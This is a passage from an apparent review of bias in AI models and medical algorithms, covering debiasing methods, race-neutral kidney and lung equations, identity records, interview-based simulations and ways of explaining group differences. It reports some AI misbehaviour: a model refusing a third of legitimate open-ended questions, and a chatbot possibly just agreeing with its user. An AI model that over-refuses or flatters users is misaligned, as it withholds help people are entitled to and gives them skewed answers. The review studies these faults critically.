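Retraining can teach the distinction more directly. *DART* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on explanations of whether a question calls for treating groups differently. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the benchmark questions rose from 39.0% to 68.8%. Nearly all of the gain came from questions where groups should be treated alike, on which accuracy rose from 11.3% to 72.6%. On questions where groups differ, accuracy barely changed, from 65.9% to 65.2%. Before retraining, then, this model's main fault was treating groups differently too often, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety training makes models blind to identity.

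As the answers improved, some explanations got worse. In the paper's example, a user asks whether a Catholic diocese may favour Catholics when hiring a director of religious education. The original model wrongly answered no, but gave a harmless reason, that hiring should depend on qualifications. After training, the model correctly answered yes, but added that "Catholics possess superior moral understanding". The real reason is the nature of the job, but the model instead cited a supposed trait of the group, which is close to essentialism. A test that scored only the answer would have counted this as an improvement.

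Pan and colleagues looked for explanations that had become more harmful, used another model to help write safer versions, and trained on those as well. The number of worsened explanations fell by 72.6%. According to the paper, the repaired examples came from the test questions, so the method may do less well on new ones. A separate set of 280 open-ended questions about medicine, law, policy and education is a better check. On these questions, appropriate answers rose from 39.8% to 77.5%, and refusals fell from 34.3% to 3.0%.

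### The methods compared

| Method | What it changes | What improved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a gender direction | Word embeddings | Stereotyped analogies fell from 19% to 6% | Gendered groupings, which programs recovered about 90% of the time |
| Balanced or swapped examples | Training data | Equal exposure to "he" and "she" | Links between other words, plus new false sentences |
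| Preference tuning | The model's parameters | Answers to direct questions | Word associations and patterns across many stories |
| Instructions | The prompt | Small gaps in simple hiring tests | Gaps of up to 12 points in realistic ones, and worse recognition of real differences |
| Internal edits | Representations while the model runs | Hiring gaps below 2.5 points | Some loss of general ability, and possible bias through other features |
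| Reasoning | The steps before an answer | Association scores fell by about 70% for GPT and Claude | Little change for Gemini and Llama, and biased decisions with neutral reasons |
| Two-stage questions | The order of decisions | Accuracy in two of four scenarios | Too many distinctions in the other two |
| Retraining with repaired explanations | The model's parameters | Accuracy where groups should be treated alike | No gain where groups differ, and some harmful explanations |

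Many employers and hospitals can't use all of these methods, because customers who reach a commercial model over the internet can change the prompt and often the reasoning setting, but usually can't edit the model's internal representations. Internal edits, which did best in realistic hiring tests, are therefore available mainly to the companies that make the models and to people who run open models.

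## Other ways to represent a person's identity

Most remedies keep labels such as "Black" or "woman" and try to limit what a model does with them. A designer can also replace the label with something more informative. The evidence for these alternatives comes from fields as different as kidney medicine and child psychology, so this section applies each one to the same example, in which a user asks a language model for a story about a Nigerian woman engineer.

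A request for a story about a Nigerian woman engineer gives the model a nationality, a gender and a job, and the model has to invent everything else. If it works from those labels alone, it might write about a gifted girl from a poor village who defies her elders and comes home to install electric light. One such story is harmless, but if a thousand users get it, they learn to see Nigerian women engineers as all alike.

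### Kidney tests without race

Doctors use the creatinine in a patient's blood to estimate how much the kidneys filter each minute. Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026), in *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, trace the adjustment for race to a 1999 equation. Its developers justified it with the claim that Black people have more muscle on average, since muscle produces creatinine. A widely used equation from 2009 kept the adjustment:

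estimate = (value from creatinine, age and sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black.

Suppose a white woman and a Black woman of the same age have identical blood tests, and the value from creatinine, age and sex is 18. The white woman's estimate stays at 18, while the Black woman's is multiplied by 1.159, which gives about 20.9. In the United States, a patient who isn't yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. The white woman qualifies immediately, but the Black woman has to wait until her value before multiplication falls to 17.3 (20 / 1.159).

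The multiplier applied a belief about a group to every member. A slight Black woman got the same 15.9% increase as a Black weightlifter. If muscle was the concern, the equation should have included a measure of muscle or used a blood test that depends less on it.

In 2021, a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new equation that uses only creatinine, age and sex. Its developers had refitted the whole equation without race instead of just deleting the multiplier from the old one. OPTN, the network that runs the transplant waiting list, made race-neutral estimates compulsory in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to give back the waiting time that Black patients had lost.

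Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues compared transplant rates before and after this second change in a study that HealthDay (2026) describes as quasi-experimental, meaning that nobody assigned patients at random. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), more than 21,000 Black candidates regained a median of 1.7 years, and the average wait for a kidney is three to five years. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group whose doctors took part in the study, reports 5.3 more transplants for every 1,000 listings of Black candidates. This modest gain has since levelled off. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, the kidney specialist Pranav Garimella explains that the policy compensated for past disadvantage but did not make it easier to get onto the list, and that other groups did not receive fewer transplants as a result.

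Gaps in old records limited how many patients the correction helped. CU Anschutz reports that 32% of Black candidates' listings gained waiting time in the year after the change. At the Chicago centre that Obayemi and colleagues studied, 109 of 274 patients gained time, with a mean of 2.7 years. Another 104 gained none because the hospital could not find the laboratory results it needed.

A different blood test may also change who benefits. Some equations add cystatin C, a protein that depends less on muscle than creatinine does. UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* reports how long patients had before their kidneys failed. With the creatinine equation, Black patients had 23 months and white patients had 22, compared with 21 and 26 months when cystatin C was added. Neither difference was statistically significant, so this is only weak evidence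 that adding cystatin C makes the times less equal.

### Lung tests and the cost of averaging

A spirometer measures how much air a person can blow out in one second. Doctors compare the result with the amount they expect from a healthy person of the same age, sex and height. For a long time, many also adjusted for race. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* (Horsfall, Bondaronek and colleagues, 2025) traces the practice to Samuel Cartwright, a plantation doctor who measured lower lung capacity in enslaved Black people and presented it as proof that they were fit for slavery.

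Equations published in 2012 still predicted that healthy Black people would have smaller lungs than healthy white people. In 2022 their developers produced a single equation for everyone, which gives equal weight to four racial groups. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) shows that this equation contains a hidden assumption about race.

Black Americans blow out less air on average than white Americans of the same age, sex and height. Part of the gap may come from pollution, dangerous work and other harmful exposures, and a doctor should count that part as damage. The rest may be harmless variation. Any averaged prediction implies a split between the two:

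implied share due to exposure = (averaged prediction − Black prediction) / (white prediction − Black prediction).

Suppose that the 2012 equations predict 3.0 litres for a Black woman and 3.5 litres for a white woman of the same age and height, and that the averaged equation predicts 3.31 litres for both. The averaged equation then implicitly attributes 0.31 / 0.5, or 62%, of the gap to social conditions. Adibi and Sadatsafavi found this share for Black Americans. An earlier study led by Adibi attributed only 26% of the gap to social conditions, which could be too low because surveys don't record every harmful exposure. But the 62% results from giving four groups equal weight, not from a medical judgment.

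If the Black woman blows out 2.7 litres, her result is 90% of the old prediction but only 82% of the new one. Her lungs haven't changed, but she now looks sicker, which can help or harm her:

- She is more likely to get a diagnosis. Vyas and Levy (2026), in *From Recommendation to Reality*, cite a study in which the people whom the new equation reclassified as abnormal went on to lose lung function faster. This suggests that the old equations had missed real disease.
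- She may be less likely to get surgery for lung cancer. When researchers gave American surgeons hypothetical cases, Horsfall and colleagues report, switching to race-neutral results reduced referrals of Black patients from 79% to 53%.
- She may fail the medical test for a job such as firefighting.
- She may qualify for compensation. One model predicted that eligibility would double among Black adults and fall by a quarter among white adults.

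The US Department of Veterans Affairs paused its switch because of the effects on surgery and compensation.

Researchers can check kidney equations against a slow but accurate measurement. Lung equations have no such standard, because nobody can measure how well a sick person's lungs would work if they were healthy. Some researchers instead check which equation best predicts deaths. Adibi and Sadatsafavi tested this approach with a deliberately absurd equation that predicts the same healthy volume for every adult. For deaths within ten years, it ranked people correctly 79% of the time, compared with 64% for the averaged equation and 60% for the race-specific one. It probably did better because lung volume falls with age and older people die sooner. An equation can therefore predict deaths well even if it is wrong about healthy lung volume.

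### The case for keeping race in the model

Some researchers think removing race can hurt the patients it is meant to help. Two medical societies kept race in their calculators for chest surgery and bone fractures because removing it reduced accuracy too much, which they considered unfair to underserved patients.

*Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* (Behmard, Koshechkin and colleagues, 2025) goes further and recommends a separate model for each race. It compares one neural network trained on all patients, without race as an input, with two networks, one trained on Black patients and the other on white patients. The shared network underestimated Black patients' risk of worsening kidney disease by 3.8 percentage points, and the separate networks almost eliminated this error. But among patients whose disease did not progress, the separate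 networks raised false alarms for 16.9% of Black patients and 4.0% of white patients.

This is weak evidence, because the paper is inconsistent about where its data came from and its figures contradict each other. It reports that a high-risk result was correct about 64% of the time for both races, but its counts give 58% for Black patients and 67% for white patients. The general argument is stronger than this example. If race stands in for causes that nobody has measured, a model that omits race can be wrong about a whole group.

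Patients may also mind the use of race less than doctors expect. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's survey of 994 adults in 43 countries, 75% were comfortable with race as an input to medical calculators, but only 47% were comfortable with a postal code, a common substitute. However, between 22% and 43% did not see themselves in the racial categories offered, depending on the calculator.

A writer can't replace an identity label with a measurement, as a doctor sometimes can with a blood test, but can still ask what the label stands in for. If a user wants a story about a Nigerian engineer to teach children how bridges work, the relevant facts are the width of the river, the load and the budget. "Nigerian" may matter only for the setting. It doesn't indicate whether the engineer is patient or funny, so the model has to invent those traits, as it would for any character.

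### Several records instead of one

Race covers several things that don't always match, as Hanna and colleagues describe in their scheme. Suppose Tola Adeyemi was born in Lagos to a Nigerian father and a Scottish mother and now works in Houston.

| Record | Entry for Tola | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Her own words | "Nigerian, Yoruba, half Scottish" | Describing her as she wishes |
| Box on an American form | Black or African American | Comparison with the census |
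| Strangers' guesses in Houston | Usually Black, sometimes Hispanic | Studies of discrimination |
| Strangers' guesses in Lagos | Often white or foreign | Studies of how race varies by place |
| Skin tone | Light brown | Tests of cameras and face classifiers |
| Ancestry | West African and Scottish | Some genetic research |

Different descriptions of a person's identity can all be correct, but they aren't interchangeable. For example, if a face classifier is tested only on people who ticked "Black" on a form, the test may include few faces with a particular skin tone.

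Datasets often mix self-reported race with race assigned by someone else, without documenting the difference. The data behind the lung equations combine both kinds, and at some sites the investigators assigned one race to everybody. Giving equal weight to four groups doesn't help much if people were sorted into those groups inconsistently.

The more detailed the records are, the fewer people share the same combination of values. Five fields with five possible values each make 3,125 combinations, so a company with 10,000 employees would have on average about three people in each. That is too few to show whether the company promotes women like Tola fairly. Anyone who obtained the file could probably also work out which row was hers, even without a name. An auditor can merge combinations until the groups are large enough, but this brings back broad categories.

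Open text has a similar drawback. Tola can describe herself as she likes, but someone has to sort thousands of descriptions into groups before anyone can compare her pay with other people's. If a language model does the sorting, its output determines who is counted as Black.

Giving a model Tola's full record might not improve the story either. A human writer would use only the details the scene needs, but the model could use every entry and produce an engineer who thinks about her Scottish grandmother while inspecting a drain. GPT-4 made this mistake when it spoke as a person with impaired vision.

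### Interviews instead of labels

None of these records shows whether Tola trusts banks or goes to church. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou et al., 2024) tested how much such information helps a model simulate a person. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, on topics ranging from their childhood to their experiences of arrest. The participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and retook it two weeks later.

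The researchers then had a model answer the survey as each participant, using different kinds of information about that person. They withheld the answer to whichever question they were testing. The latest version of the study uses Claude Opus 5.5.

| What the model had to work with | Answers that matched the participant's |
|---|---|
| Demographic labels | 60.4% |
| A paragraph the participant wrote | 59.7% |
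| The interview | 69.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| The interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| For comparison: the participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Predicting the most common answer for everyone would have been right 59.3% of the time. So the demographic labels, which researchers often use to simulate people, improved accuracy by only about one percentage point.

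The study also tested directly for stereotyping by checking whether a simulation's answers were closer to the real person's or to those of a simulation based on labels alone. When the simulation had only the participant's paragraph, its answers were closer to the label-based ones by 15.6 points. When it had the interview and survey answers, they were closer to the real person's by 3.6 points. A long account of someone's life and opinions therefore mostly prevented stereotyping, but a short biography didn't.

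Interviews also reduced flattening. The simulated answers had 70% of the spread of the real answers when they were based on labels, and 87% when they were based on the interview and survey answers.

However, the extra information didn't help the model predict how people would behave in games played for real money. When the study first came out, Park told Stanford HAI that models given interviews fall back on generalisations about race less often. The newer results support this for stereotyping in general, but the gap in accuracy between the best-predicted and worst-predicted racial groups was 1.8 points larger with the interview alone than with labels. In *Interview-Informed Generative Agents for Product Discovery* (Wang and Siu, 2026), simulations of office workers matched the overall spread of opinions about new products but failed to reproduce the particular people they were supposed to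 represent.

The main drawback is the loss of privacy. A two-hour life story reveals far more than a ticked box, and removing the person's name doesn't make it anonymous. But a model doesn't seem to need the whole story. When Park and colleagues randomly deleted 80% of each transcript, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%, and when they replaced the transcript with a bullet-point summary, it was 68.7%.

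Researchers who want to know only about groups may not need interviews. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a model that uses no interviews or individual records. On unseen questions, about 4.5% of its answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with 5.6% for an estimate that uses the national figure. The improvement is small, and the model can't provide information about any particular woman.

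An interview with a real Nigerian engineer would give the story details that no label contains, such as how she argues with a contractor or what she listens to on the drive to the site. But readers might recognise her, so she would have to agree to the interview being used. If the model used the same interview for every such request, it would also present one woman's habits as typical of Nigerian engineers.

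### Asking, ignoring or hedging

A model can also decide case by case whether identity matters. *From Bias Mitigation to Bias Negotiation* (Dunivin, Han and Bollenbacher, 2026) proposes training models to do this, and calls it "bias negotiation". The model could ask for more information, set identity aside and explain why, mention a group tendency with its uncertainty, describe the social circumstances, or revise its answer when the user objects. To choose well among these, it would have to compare the harm of ignoring identity with the harm of bringing it up.

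Suppose a parent asks about a quiet daughter who can't concentrate at school. Clinicians have long tended to overlook attention disorders and autism in girls, so a model that ignores her sex could repeat their mistake. It would also be a mistake to assume she has one of these conditions because she is a quiet girl. A good answer would mention the pattern and ask what else the parent has noticed. To answer this way, a model needs both difference awareness and the judgement to act on it in a conversation.

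The evidence that models can do this is thin. Dunivin and colleagues interviewed five chatbots in November 2024. Claude 3 Opus first said that it should treat everyone as a unique individual, then agreed that a mathematics tutor should be aware of how gender affects girls' confidence. But the interviewer had suggested that gender was useful in teaching, so the chatbot may just have been agreeing with its user. Describing a good procedure is also much easier than following it, and the researchers found that the chatbots sometimes applied their principles inconsistently or fell back on generic statements about fairness.

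Another of their experiments is a good argument for asking people about themselves instead of guessing. GPT-4o read angry reviews of doctors and guessed whether a man or a woman had written each one. With an ordinary prompt, it guessed "woman" for 90% of the men's reviews and was right 53% of the time overall. When the prompt told it to consider how men and women express emotion, its accuracy rose to 62%. The stereotype contained some information, but the model still guessed "woman" for 62% of the men's reviews.

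A voice gives speech systems even more information for guessing a person's identity. Ambilduke and colleagues propose that a system should adapt to a speaker's age or gender only when the speaker asks. The eight models they tested did badly both at adapting when asked and at not adapting otherwise. When told to choose health advice that fitted the speaker's voice, the models chose correctly for 83% of female voices but only 32% of male ones. This was mostly because they tended to choose the advice for women, since they leaned the same way when given only a transcript.

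Stating the speaker's gender in text largely solved that problem. But in tasks where identity was irrelevant, labels increased the share of stereotyped answers by 4.7 percentage points for women and 20.1 points for elderly speakers, compared with the voice alone. So a model that seems fair may only have failed to detect the speaker's gender or age. A voice is also a poor basis for medical advice because it doesn't reveal a person's anatomy. The system has to ask about it, or say who needs a test such as cervical screening and let listeners decide whether that includes them.

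The model might ask where and when the story should take place, or set it at a water plant in Port Harcourt without asking and offer to move it. It has no reason to ask about the user's own race. Asking works less well when the person concerned isn't in the conversation. An employer who wants a summary of Tola's application can't say how she sees herself, and may not want to find out.

### Giving a different explanation

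Sometimes an answer should include a group difference, but the model can still choose how to explain it. Suppose Tola is the only woman on a building site in a story. The narrator could imply that women don't like such work, or mention that the foreman hires his friends' sons.

People can understand the second kind of explanation, in which a group's traits are products of its position in society. *Structural thinking about social categories* (Vasilyeva and Lombrozo) documented this in three studies with 281 participants. *Verbally Highlighting Extrinsic Causes of Novel Social Disparities* (Peretz-Lange and Muentener, 2021) found that naming an outside cause helped children see a low-status group as disadvantaged rather than inferior. The inequalities in that study were new to the children, so they had no earlier explanation to give up.

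Findings about invented groups may not apply to real ones. In *How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs*, Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues (2025) first had people read about invented groups. Generic statements made readers essentialise those groups more than statements about quantities or individuals did, which supports Rhodes and colleagues in their disagreement with Hoicka and colleagues. In a second experiment, some readers also got a structural explanation of the generic statement. The explanation reduced essentialist interpretations for invented groups but slightly increased them for real ones, such as Mexican immigrants.

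This result suggests that adding historical context may not correct a stereotype. Perhaps readers took the explanation as confirmation that the claim was true and ignored the cause. If so, a model might do better to replace the generic statement with a figure and its cause, but the experiment didn't test that.

A model may also have to reply when a user states a stereotype. Allaway, Taneja and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Countering Essentialism through Social Bias Reasoning*, generated five kinds of reply to stereotypes that people had found in online posts. For "women are vain", the replies would be roughly as follows:

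- name individual women who aren't vain
- name kinds of women who aren't vain
- point out that men can be vain too
- point out that lots of people can be vain
- call for tolerance of all groups

Crowdworkers role-playing as content moderators most often chose the reply about lots of people and liked the counterexamples least. Many of the counterexamples were false (one list of Ethiopians included Michael Jackson), but the ranking stayed the same when the researchers left these out. Psychologists have also found that people tend to dismiss individuals who don't fit a stereotype as special cases.

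The study measured which replies people preferred, not whether a reply changed anyone's mind. Most of the crowdworkers were white or male, while the stereotypes were often about Black people or women. None of the five replies gave a structural explanation, so the study can't show how one would compare with the others.

If the user adds that the engineer should be submissive "because Nigerian women are", the model could make her deferential to her father and ruthless with suppliers, and give her a sister who is neither. The most popular reply would be that lots of people can be submissive, which is true but doesn't help anyone write the story.

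### What audits and communities add

Auditors will need broad categories whichever of these options developers choose. To find out whether a model's Nigerian engineers all come from poor villages, an auditor has to collect many stories and record each character's gender, class and home town. Similarly, the kidney reform let hospitals give waiting time back to Black patients only because the waiting list recorded who had identified as Black. A designer can often keep race in a separate file for checks like these and leave it out of the decision formula. Small groups are less of a problem in audits of stories than in audits of patients, because an auditor can generate more stories.

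Someone also has to judge the stories, and Nigerians will disagree about which are good. One engineer may want the story to include the sexism she met at work, while another may be tired of stories about women that cover nothing else. Surveys about lung tests show how much the choice of judges can matter. In Adibi and Sadatsafavi's international survey, 40% of the public preferred the race-specific equations and 28% the averaged one. In a survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended the race-specific equations and 64% preferred the averaged one. A developer who consults only one adviser or one profession will miss some of these differences, so it is better to ask several Nigerian engineers separately and record where they disagree.

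Their advice can also create a new stereotype. If they dislike the village girl and the developer tells the model to write about confident software founders in Lagos instead, a thousand users will all get the founder. The developer has to ask the model for a range of characters, then count the different kinds it writes to check that they vary.
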